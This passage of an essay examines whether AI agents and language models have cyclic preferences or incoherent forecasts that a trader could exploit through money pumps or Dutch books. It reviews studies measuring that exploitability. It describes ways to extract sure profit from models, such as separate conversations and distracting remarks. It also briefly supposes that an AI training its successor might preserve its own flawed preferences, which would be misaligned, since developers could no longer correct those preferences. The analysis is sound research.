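Its values did not become consistent either. It still values swapping A for C and swapping B for A at 10, when both should be 9.5. If it had broken ties by swapping, it would have made two more trades, paid 3.5 in total, and ended with all three values correct.

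The loss depends on how fast the agent learns. If each update moved a value only halfway towards its new level, the agent would make 12 trades and pay 6, ending up with A again. The size of the fee matters less. With full updates, the agent makes 21 trades and pays 2.10 if the fee is 0.1, and makes 201 trades and pays 2.01 if the fee is 0.01. A trader who lowers the fee to prolong the trading earns slightly less.

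If trading is free, the agent never stops. After each swap it finds another swap that it values at 11, so its updated value is still 0 + 11 = 11. Its values pass the Bellman check, but it never receives the 11 because it never keeps anything. Any fee, however small, would bring the updated value below 11, and the agent could learn from the difference. Discounting, which gives later results less weight, would also stop it.

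### Inconsistent values and mistaken values

The agent that trades for free has values that agree with one another but are wrong. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) measures inconsistency and inaccuracy separately. The Bellman error measures inconsistency as the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The value error is the distance between an estimate and the true value. The paper studies agents that discount the future. If such an agent's Bellman error is zero for every action in every state, its value error must be zero too.

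This guarantee fails when the data have gaps. Suppose an agent discounts value by 1% per step, and no action ever earns a reward, so all true values are zero. Its data cover only the step from a first state to a second. If it values the second state at 100 and the first at 99, its values satisfy the Bellman equation for every step in the data, because 0.99 × 100 = 99, even though both values are badly wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through another example, about when to replace an engine, in which the Bellman error is zero but the value error is large.

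Even with complete data, the Bellman error can be small when the values are badly wrong. If the same agent overestimates everything by 100, the errors on the two sides of the equation almost cancel, leaving a Bellman error of only 100 − 99 = 1. Random errors of plus or minus 1 would produce a Bellman error of about the same average size. In practice, Fujimoto and colleagues found that value functions trained to minimise the Bellman error directly were more consistent but less accurate than those trained by repeatedly fitting the values to a temporarily fixed target.

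Chess engines illustrate both faults. *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that an engine that evaluated every position as a win for White would be perfectly consistent, since no move would ever change its evaluation. Such an engine would be useless, whereas Stockfish plays far better than any human even though its evaluation of a move can change once the move is played.

Mistaken values can also keep an agent stuck in unproductive behavior, even without a money pump. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play Atari games using a learned estimate of the reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the learned reward gave it credit for being close to success. In *Private Eye*, another agent walked back and forth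 below a suspect's window instead of catching him.

Unlike the trading agent, these agents wouldn't change their behaviour by learning from each result, because standing on the ladder or pacing below the window earned them the reward they expected. Someone would have to correct the reward.

### Do trained agents have cyclic preferences?

Brown and Young (2026) measured how closely the choices of trained agents fit a single ranking. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Twelve learned to pursue one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to pursue one object and then another. During training, each maze contained only the object that the agent was supposed to reach.

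Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours and shapes the agents had never seen, with 100 trials per pair. If an agent's preferences formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores for the objects could fit all its choices. They therefore gave each object one score, based on three quarters of the data, and used the scores to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

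The preferences were therefore mostly coherent, even though nothing in the training required this. One likely reason is that the agents valued objects for their features, such as being a cross. The other 10% or so of the pairs aren't necessarily parts of cycles, since some could be near ties decided by chance.

Agents trained to seek one kind of object and then another often continued to value the features of the first. These values are mistaken by the standard of the second goal, but an agent that gives each object a single score still can't be led through a cycle of trades.

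The experiment did not test the more dangerous fault. The agents chose between two objects in front of them and never had to give up one they already held, and Brown and Young didn't offer them a series of trades.

### Does training remove the loops?

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that incoherent agents face pressure to become more coherent. An agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or more coherent rivals might outcompete it.

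Her example is an assistant program that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for something no better than the original membership. The program has a reason to change if it actually wants a good membership and more money but weighs the two inconsistently, though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Its owner and makers also have a reason to change it, since they too would rather not waste $1 a week.

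Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and she notes that people remain incoherent after a very long period of evolution. She also says that an agent or its maker needs some way of noticing the incoherence, caring about it and making changes. The trading agent shows that ordinary learning can correct some faults without anyone noticing the inconsistency.

But the agent corrected its values only for the swaps it made. If its training had never included these trades, it would have gone on valuing them at 11. If its developers had then switched off learning before releasing it, a trader could have collected 1.5 per lap. Including the trades in training would have fixed the problem, and the agent would have paid the fees only in simulation. So we should expect training to remove the loops it includes, but to be much less reliable at removing others.

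Bales rejects the stronger claim that AI systems as capable as humans will avoid exploitation altogether. He also denies that avoiding exploitation would imply that they act as though they maximise expected utility.

He thinks complete immunity to money pumps would bring few benefits. An agent can be pumped only if there is a trader who knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Such a trader could often use fraud, threats or superior knowledge instead, and these also work on agents with perfectly coherent preferences.

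*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* replies to a similar objection by arguing that coherence isn't really about traders, because the world constantly presents agents with choices and an incoherent agent can waste opportunities even if no one exploits it. Bales agrees that ordinary events can cause such losses. But he thinks this is a reason to remove only the inconsistencies likely to matter in ordinary life, whereas a hostile trader could look for any that remained.

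Making an agent immune to money pumps also has drawbacks. Developers could spend the same effort on other abilities, such as understanding financial markets. Maximising expected utility exactly takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent describes the world in enough detail. An AI system that helped to train its successor might also prefer not to remove its own preference cycle from the successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and could train its successor to prefer A to C instead. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse.

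Bales adds that competition hasn't stopped company boards from deciding by majority vote, which can produce cycles. This is weak evidence, because majority voting may rarely produce them. He also cites a suggestion that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. In a 2023 survey, experts likewise judged that smarter entities behave less coherently, but they gave general impressions of behaviour and did not report tests for cycles.

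Even an agent that nobody could exploit might not maximise expected utility in the orthodox sense, because there is no full money-pump argument for continuity. For example, an agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a particular disaster, however small. This violates continuity, but the agent gets a little safety for its penny, so it doesn't face a guaranteed loss. Since any behaviour fits some utility function, we can't predict anything about what an AI system will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility unless we also know what kinds of things it cares about.

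Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that pressure to perform well should push AI systems towards avoiding exploitation, especially in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

Chess engines seem to fit this description. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman learned engine that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the evaluation. Among 400,000 such positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3%, but by more than 0.25 in only 0.05%.

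Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced failures, but only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. In a related test, which rotated or mirrored boards in ways that shouldn't change the evaluation, a program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. An engine can therefore be consistent enough to beat any human and still have many more conflicts than random sampling reveals, which an adversary could find by searching for them.

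## Must a language model's choices contain cycles?

A language model computes how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text, rather than storing a table of values that someone could search for cycles. The program that runs the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The program can always pick the most likely token, which engineers call greedy selection, or pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which they call sampling.

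The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this design makes incoherence unavoidable. More practice could correct the trading agent's values, but Goldstein thinks no amount of training could correct a language model's, because finding the most likely answer to a question about what to do is a different task from finding the best thing to do. He concludes that such a model is guaranteed to have forecasts that allow a Dutch book and preferences that contain a cycle.

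### Picking the likeliest answer

Suppose A and B can't both happen, and someone asks a model three yes-or-no questions in separate conversations, about A, B and "A or B". The model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are consistent, but under greedy selection the model outputs "no" for A, "no" for B and "yes" for "A or B".

Some philosophers think a speaker may assert whatever she finds most likely, which would allow people to talk this way. Goldstein therefore moves on to answers that cost money. In his main example, the model is unsure which of three forecasts is right, though each obeys the laws of probability.

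| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Forecast 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Forecast 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Likeliest answer** | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| **Weighted average** | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The most probable of the three answers for A is "30%", with a probability of 0.4. For B it is "40%", also with a probability of 0.4. But forecasts 2 and 3 both give "30%" for "A or B", so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and is more probable than "70%".

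Goldstein turns these answers into bets by asking the model for the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens. The model buys a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30, so it starts out $40 down. If A or B happens, it collects $100 on one ticket and owes $100 on the ticket it sold, and if neither happens, no ticket pays, so it loses $40 either way.

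An agent that averaged the forecasts would be safe, because a weighted average of coherent forecasts is coherent. The agent's credence in A would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, and its credences in A and B would add up to its credence in "A or B".

### Rankings that outvote one another

The argument about preferences has the same structure. The model is uncertain how to rank three options and divides its probability among four consistent rankings. When someone asks it to choose between two of the options, the probability that it picks a given one is the total probability of the rankings that place that option higher.

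| Ranking, best first | Weight | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | | | 0.2 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

Under greedy selection, the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it would also pay a little for each swap, a trader can move it from A to C, then to B, and back to A, leaving it with the same item and less money.

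This is a voting cycle, with weights in place of voters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the discovery of such cycles to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections and describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". The same problem can arise when developers train a model on people's ratings. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent the raters' majority preferences if they form a cycle (*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, 2025).

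Averaging would also prevent this cycle, but the agent would need to know how much better one option is than another, which rankings alone don't show. Suppose each ranking gives 2 points to its best option, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. A's average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and B and C also average 1, so the agent is indifferent among the three and won't pay for any swap. Other scores might break the tie, but there still couldn't be a cycle because each option would have a single average.

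In both examples the model's uncertainty is coherent, and the loss comes from how the model turns that uncertainty into an answer. The model could therefore be described as having coherent beliefs but acting on them badly. Goldstein rejects this description because he holds that an internal state is a belief only if it works together with desires to produce broadly coherent action, whereas a model's word probabilities lead directly to words. This dispute is about what to call the internal state, and the model loses its $40 on either view.

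### How much uncertainty does it take?

A model can spread its probability over every possible ranking without its choices forming a cycle, contrary to Goldstein's claim that a cycle is certain once the probability is spread over enough rankings. For example, a model could give the ranking A, B, C a probability of 0.3, the rankings A, C, B and B, A, C 0.2 each, and the other three rankings 0.1 each. A then beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, B beats C by the same margin, and A beats C by 0.7 to 0.3, so the model's choices follow the single ranking A, B, C. If we picked the six probabilities at random, with every combination equally likely, we would get a cycle only about one time in sixteen.

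Cycles are easier to produce when there are more options. Seven options form 21 pairs, and of the 2,097,152 ways to pick a winner in every pair, only 5,040 contain no cycle. If a model's answers were independent of one another, a cycle would be nearly certain. But the rankings a model treats as plausible may largely agree, since hardly any of them will put a broken leg above a mild headache. Goldstein grants that the extent of the problem depends on whether they do.

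A small change to the forecasts can also remove the Dutch book. Suppose forecast 3 gave B a 15% chance instead of 10%, and so gave "A or B" 35%. Forecasts 2 and 3 would no longer agree about "A or B", the most likely answer would be 70%, and the model's three prices would be coherent. The model would no longer lose money on the three tickets, though Goldstein could still show it was inconsistent by asking whether the chance of "A or B" is either 30% or 35%, because it would answer yes. He says in a footnote that the result requires the most likely forecast to have a probability below 0.5, and the other forecasts to disagree with one another on some questions but agree on a question that connects them. He leaves these conditions out of the abstract, where he calls the result guaranteed.

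He adds that sampling makes a model more inconsistent. He is right about forecasts, because any uncertainty will sometimes produce inconsistent answers. A model that is unsure whether A's chance is 30% or 10% will sometimes answer 30% for A and, in another conversation, 90% for "not A", which add up to 120%. He also claims that two rankings are enough to produce a cycle in preferences, but this is not always true. If the rankings are A, B, C and A, C, B, A always wins both of its comparisons, so no cycle can occur. Even with the weights in his own table, a sampling model gives the three cyclic answers only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time. A trader dealing with such a model is in much the same position as a bookmaker facing a noisy bettor.

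There is also a general reason why uncertainty need not lead to cycles. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that has to state its choice in a single token exactly follows the rule economists call conditional logit. Each option has a score, and the option with the higher score is more likely to be chosen. If each option's score stayed the same whatever the alternative was, the model's most likely answers would always follow one ranking, even when the probabilities were close. A cycle requires scores that change with the alternative. The trading agent had the same weakness because it learned a separate value for every swap.

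### Do the probabilities follow the meaning?

Goldstein assumes that a model's probabilities depend on what a question means, a condition he calls semantic coherence. For example, "yes" should be as likely after "Is A true?" as "no" is after "Is A not true?". He treats this as part of being ideally rational, since reasoning that ignores meaning can't be relied on to lead from true premises to true conclusions.

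A model could give coherent answers by violating the condition. In the yes-or-no example, if it was going to reject both A and B, it could put all its probability on "no" for "A or B". Goldstein replies that this would make it worse at predicting text, because people who accept A usually accept "A or B" too, and its training data would contain many of them. That is a good reply for a model trained only to imitate text, but developers can also train a model on how good its answers are. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalising a model in proportion to the largest sure profit that a bookmaker could make from its stated probabilities. Developers can compute this penalty without knowing the right answers, and it is zero only when the probabilities are coherent.

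In any case, the models that researchers have tested don't seem to meet the condition. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B each of their forecasting questions five times, and 95% of the answers were identical every time. The model's forecasts were still incoherent, although answers this stable should have been coherent if they followed the meaning of the questions. Averaging the repeated answers helped only a little. If the model had been drawing at random from orderly forecasts like those in Goldstein's table, averaging enough answers would have led to 21%, 25% and 46%. So most of this model's incoherence seems to come from related questions eliciting conflicting opinions, rather than from random variation in its answers.

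In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption about preferences more directly. They asked five models which of two moral wrongs was worse and read the probabilities of the two answers before the model produced any text. Then they checked whether any mixture of consistent rankings could yield those probabilities, as one should if Goldstein's picture is right. Only 13 of 60 sets of choices passed, and none of the 24 sets that contained a cycle did. The cycles are real, and uncertainty among consistent rankings can't fully explain them.

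Chawla and colleagues found more support for a mixture of rankings, which often predicted new choices by seven open models better than a single noisy ranking did. The two results are compatible, because a mixture can improve predictions without fitting the probabilities exactly. But their method recovered just one ranking for some models. For Gemma 4 31B, it did so on three of four tasks, including a set of moral dilemmas. A single ranking with independent noise produces no cycle among the most likely answers, because the higher-ranked option in each pair is chosen more than half the time.

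### Is the agent the model or the conversation?

So far, each question has come in a new conversation. Within a single conversation, though, the program gives the model the whole transcript each time it answers. If the transcript already contains 30% for A and 40% for B, a capable model should answer 70% for "A or B", because only that answer is consistent with the first two.

The same thing can happen with the four rankings. Suppose the model uses its earlier answers to rule out rankings. It first picks A over B, which leaves A > B > C and C > A > B. It then picks B over C, which leaves only A > B > C. When the trader offers C for A, the model refuses, although it would have accepted in a new conversation.

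If the trader starts with C and A instead, the model picks C, which rules out the ranking A, B, C. It then picks B over A, so A comes last. The choices within each conversation are consistent, but the model ranks A first in one and last in the other.

Goldstein therefore distinguishes two things that might count as the agent. One is the model, the trained network behind every conversation. The other is a "context agent", whose preferences form during a conversation and disappear when it ends. His argument casts doubt on whether the model is an agent but allows that a context agent could be fully coherent. He compares a context agent to a resolute chooser, who keeps A because she has already chosen A over B and B over C. He leaves open whether a context agent's first answers give it coherent preferences or override conflicting preferences that it still has.

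Whether the agent is the model or the single conversation affects what a loss would prove. Suppose a trader opens a new conversation for each swap, and all the conversations spend from one account. If the agent is the model, the trader has pumped it for money. If each conversation is its own agent, then each made one trade that fit its preferences, and together they resemble Rabinowicz's married couple, who lose money because their preferences differ, although each spouse's are consistent. Andrews takes a view between these and would test a model for coherence within one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in different roles ought to agree. But a company that uses a model as its purchasing agent gives it the same role in every conversation and will want its answers to agree.

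Asking related questions together can make a model much more consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 of their events in one query, its incoherence almost vanished. The model doesn't have to discover that it is inconsistent for this to work, because within a single conversation it can fit each answer to the earlier ones and avoid the conflict. It can't do this across separate conversations, because no transcript contains both conflicting answers.

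### Reasoning before answering

In Goldstein's examples, the model answers straight after the question. Many current models first write out some reasoning, which becomes part of the text they are continuing. Suppose a model writes down the three forecasts and their weights, and then the sum 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20. The most likely continuation is 21, which is the weighted average. The model is still predicting the next word, and may still be choosing the most likely one. So, contrary to what Goldstein claims, a model can work out expected values by predicting words.

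He also argues that training discourages models from giving any one next word a probability near 1, since they have to match the variety of human writing. But how high that probability should be depends on the text so far. Many words could complete a sentence about whether explanations of AI are dull, whereas only one number correctly completes a sum.

The evidence suggests that reasoning makes models' choices more consistent but doesn't remove every inconsistency. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models violated transitivity and the other axioms of expected utility theory less often when they reasoned before answering. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had reported that larger models' preferences fit a utility function better. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) suggests that reasoning matters more than size, and that current models are less coherent than such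 earlier work implied. Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to read the probabilities, so the cycles they found are weak evidence about models that reason. GPT-OSS-120B does reason, but its separate forecasts still conflicted. A model can average correctly in two conversations and still contradict itself if it starts from different forecasts in each.

One could also object that language models do much more than predict words. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that we should also see them as, for instance, advice givers and trip planners, and hold them to different standards. This doesn't refute Goldstein, who needs only the premise that a model's text depends on its word probabilities. That premise is true, but it doesn't guarantee a cycle, because those probabilities can come from a single ranking or follow a correct calculation.

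Goldstein suggests that if AI systems with a lot of resources turned against people, people could use money pumps to take those resources away. He adds that at first it wouldn't matter if the systems knew they were exploitable, because their word probabilities would still determine their actions. But those probabilities depend on the text the model is given, so a warning about money pumps or a list of its recent trades could change them. Goldstein accepts something close to this when he says that short conversations may be safer than long ones, because a long conversation gives a model's preferences time to settle. His pump would therefore work reliably only on a system that couldn't see its earlier trades.

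## How much could be taken from today's language models, and does pointing out the conflict help?

A bookmaker can bet against a language model without knowing how it works. He can ask for forecasts in separate conversations, treat each forecast as a price, and have a computer find the combination of bets that wins the most in the worst case. Andrews and Sarkar made this calculation for 15 models, using forecasts of share prices. They placed no bets, so their figures measure how exploitable the models are, not actual losses.

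### Fourteen questions about a share

For each share, the researchers gave the model the previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" means more than one standard deviation of the recent returns. There are 14 ways to choose some but not all of these ranges. For each choice, they started a new conversation and asked the model for the probability that the return would fall in one of the chosen ranges.

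In one of their examples, the model gave a small fall a probability of 40%, a small rise 38.33%, and "a small fall or a small rise" 81.67%, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Suppose a ticket on each event pays $33.33 if the event happens. The bookmaker buys tickets on the first two events from the model for a total of $26.11 and sells it a ticket on the third for $27.22. If the return falls in either small range, he collects $33.33 and pays out $33.33. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way he keeps $1.11, from tickets with a total face value of $100.

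Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, finds the most profitable set of bets for a given total face value. The profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Here, the smallest adjustment that would remove the conflict is to move each of the three forecasts by 1.11 percentage points.

Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the 14 questions for each of 100 stock-days (one share on one date). The dates all fell after the model's release, so it couldn't have seen the results in training. The average sure profit was 21 cents per $100 of tickets. It was at least 10 cents on 48 of the stock-days, at least 50 cents on 15 and at least $1 on 6. Rounding could explain no more than half a cent.

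A trading fee of a quarter of a cent per dollar of tickets would wipe out the average profit. But Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for detailed study partly because early tests suggested that it was unusually coherent. It yielded the lowest average profit of all 15 models, which included versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6. The highest was $19.94, for Mistral Small 3.2. By the same measure, the bettor who is 75% confident of heads and 75% confident of tails loses $25.

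The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, although a coherent forecast can still be badly wrong.

### How the wording changes the profit

Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B about the same 14 events.

| Change to the query | Effect on the sure profit |
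|---|---|
| Adding a count of how many past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Telling the model to make that count itself and start from it | Much higher |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Much higher |
| Asking about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Asking about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
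| Averaging up to five answers | Slightly lower |
| Adding an irrelevant remark from the user | Usually higher, sometimes about tenfold |

Remarks that the user felt optimistic about the share, or had a gut feeling of "around 70%", reduced the consistency of the model's forecasts the most. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that a phone battery was at 70%, also reduced it. A model that raises its forecast of a rise should lower its forecast of a fall by the same amount. This holds even when the user's optimism might be a reasonable ground for raising the forecast, since an optimistic user may know something about the company.

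The 21 cents may understate what a bookmaker could win from this model, because a bookmaker who writes the questions can choose which remarks to include. Andrews and Sarkar used the same remark in all 14 questions. They didn't try expressing optimism in some questions and anxiety in others, which a bookmaker could easily do.

The bookmaker also made more profit from questions about several things at once. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two shares, adding 16 questions about how the two would move together raised the average profit by 24 cents per $100. Extra questions can never reduce the best available profit, so they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were related. In the more closely related sets, the chances of some events had to add up to the chance of another. For example, one set might include the chance that share A falls sharply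 and the chances of that fall combined with each of the four possible results for share B. The closely related sets were worth 10 cents more when they linked two shares and 21 cents more when they linked two days.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the shares perform, so it also works for events nobody can check yet. For the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was 80, 70 and 77 cents respectively. All these figures come from one kind of question, and most come from one model, so forecasts about medicine or politics might be better or worse.

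### When a forecast is expected to change

A model can also violate Reflection, by giving coherent forecasts today that differ from the average of the ones it expects to give later. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, derive the largest sure loss that can result. Let D be the largest gap, for any event, between the probability the model gives now and the average probability it expects to give after learning more. A bookmaker can then be certain of taking at most this share of the model's wealth:

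largest sure loss = D / (1 + D)

If D is 0.1, the share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

A simple case leads to the same figure. Suppose a model gives rain a 40% chance but expects its later forecast, which could be anything from 0 to 100%, to average 50%. The bookmaker buys 100 tickets from the model for $40 in total, each paying $1 if it rains. The model also signs a side contract that pays it $1 for every percentage point its later forecast is above 50% and costs it $1 for every point below. Given the average the model expects, this contract is fair. Later, the bookmaker sells the tickets back at a price set by the model's new forecast.

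| | Later forecast is 30% | Later forecast is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets sold today | +$40 | +$40 |
| Side contract | −$20 | +$20 |
| Tickets bought back | −$30 | −$70 |
| **Total** | **−$10** | **−$10** |

The model loses $10 whatever the later forecast is. To express that loss as a share of wealth, suppose the bookmaker deals only with a model that can cover the worst possible result of what it signs today. The worst result is a later forecast of zero followed by rain, which would cost the model $50 on the side contract and $100 on the tickets, less the $40 it received. The model therefore needs $110, and the $10 loss is about 9% of that.

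For small gaps, the share is close to D, so a gap of one percentage point puts about 1% of the model's wealth at risk. The share can never exceed one half. It isn't comparable with the 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, which is a share of the tickets' face value rather than of wealth.

Reason and colleagues tested statistical models that only approximate the standard way of updating on evidence. They didn't test language models, so their work doesn't yet give a value of D for any chatbot. However, Andrews cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that language models violate the same condition and that further training reduced the violations.

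Their experiments also show how this kind of incoherence can affect an agent even when nobody bets against it. They had models choose which data to collect next, using formulas that should all lead to the same choice. For models that violated the condition, the formulas often led to different choices. The harm from this disagreement depended mostly on the model's accuracy, and Reason and colleagues treat incoherence as a warning that decisions may suffer.

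### Consistent about money, inconsistent about menus

Researchers have run similar tests on preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had 12 models choose between investments, each described only by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

Every model consistently favoured investments that combined higher returns with lower risk. To look for cycles, the researchers offered each model three investments, two at a time. When the first two choices implied a ranking of all three, Claude 4.5 Haiku's third choice agreed with that ranking 85.7% of the time, and every other model's did so at least 95.7% of the time.

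The models did much worse with features of the menu that shouldn't matter. Offered two identical investments labelled A and B, nine of the 12 models gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. Adding a third investment that was worse than both also changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two, though it usually didn't reverse the preference. On the researchers' scale, where 1 means no change, the averages ran from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.92 would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 by a factor of about 15.

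*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats the bias towards one label as harmless, because a model that picks between identical investments gets the same thing either way. I doubt the bias would be harmless if the model faced a trader. To measure cycles, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and cancelled out the effect of position. A trader could always put the investment he wanted the model to accept in the position it favoured, and charge a tiny fee for each swap. If the bias outweighed the fee, the model would swap one investment for a nearly identical one, then swap back, and pay both times. We can't tell from the study whether this would work, because the returns on offer differed in steps of a full percentage point.

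Older studies also found few cycles. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and found violations of transitivity only in versions trained to chat or follow instructions. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods and found that it contradicted itself less than people do in similar experiments. But two goods and a limited number of budgets give a model few opportunities to contradict itself.

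*Incoherent Values?* gave models a harder test. The researchers took 100 outcomes, such as a person being happy for ten minutes, and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. Models ranked the versions of a single outcome correctly 97.3% of the time. The researchers then had models choose between each of the seven versions and something unrelated, such as saving an alligator from death. A model should be at least as likely to choose a better version over saving the alligator as a worse one, but the rankings met this condition across all seven versions only 59.5% of the time. Scores on this second test ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 without the usual later training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

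Not every failure on this test gives a trader a cycle to exploit. If a model chooses mild happiness over the alligator 90% of the time and stronger happiness over it only 80% of the time, it fails, but it still usually prefers both to the alligator. A cycle requires it to prefer the alligator to the stronger happiness. Some failures may also be due to chance. In the published example, the researchers asked each question 20 times, so an observed rate can easily be off by ten percentage points. The 59.5% figure therefore shows that models' values are less orderly than their rankings of similar things suggest, but we can't infer from it how many models could be pumped.

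### Arguing for one option and choosing the other

Some models fail to act on reasons they have just written down. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) asked small Qwen3 models to choose between money now and more money later. In some tests, the model had to answer as a heroin patient and explain its reasoning before choosing. Offered $14 today or $280 in 19 days, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote that it would prefer the $14 and explained why, but then chose the $280. Offered $47 today or $924 in 160 days, it argued for the $47 and chose it. When the later amount rose to $925, it wrote almost the same argument but chose the $925.

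These are individual examples from a small model playing a role, so they don't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that awareness has limits, since a model could write that its preferences form a cycle, conclude that it should refuse the next swap, and accept it anyway. This mismatch would also make the model's choice harder to predict for a trader who relied on its reasoning, much as noise makes prediction harder for a bookmaker.

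Reasoning didn't always make these models more sensible, either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could find a later amount that changed the 4-billion-parameter model's answer on 26 of 27 questions when it didn't reason, but on only 10 when it did. On one of the other 17, the model took $31 today over $620 in a week, after mentioning inflation when the later amount was smaller. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised the number of questions on which the answer could be changed from 8 to 12.

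Larger models did better on a simpler test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models either $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years that only the $20,000 would meet. Claude models, GPT-5.4 and a few other leading systems chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose it only about half the time, because its answer almost always changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

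A model's actions can similarly fail to match its forecasts. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* uses diagnosis problems to test whether the probabilities a model reports could be the beliefs it acts on, and gives conditions under which they couldn't be. A Dutch book calculated from a model's reported forecasts can make the model lose money only if it would actually trade at prices based on those forecasts.

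### Has anyone taken the money?

Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody can trade against the forecasts they collected, and they use "profit" only as a measure of incoherence. The studies of preferences also recorded answers to separate questions. No model in those studies owned an item, received a series of offers to swap it, and ended up with the same item and less money.

The closest work to an actual cycle of trades seems to be a 2025 paper by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper. Andrews reports that they constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models, and takes this to show that the models' inconsistencies are directly exploitable. Their demonstration doesn't show that traders are taking money from deployed systems.

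To exploit a deployed model, a trader would need one that has authority to spend money, honours the prices it quotes and accepts every bet in the set, with no person or program checking its total position. The trader would do best by making each offer in a separate conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answers. A company that lets a model buy and sell on its behalf could remove several of these conditions without making the model more coherent, for example by limiting what it can spend or by having ordinary software check its trades as a group.

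### Training against a bookmaker

Developers could also try to train the conflicts away. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) first measured how much small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) could be exploited. He asked them about related claims, such as a claim and its negation, in several formats, including yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. When the questions shared a format, the typical sure profit was low enough to meet the criterion he had set in advance for abandoning the project.

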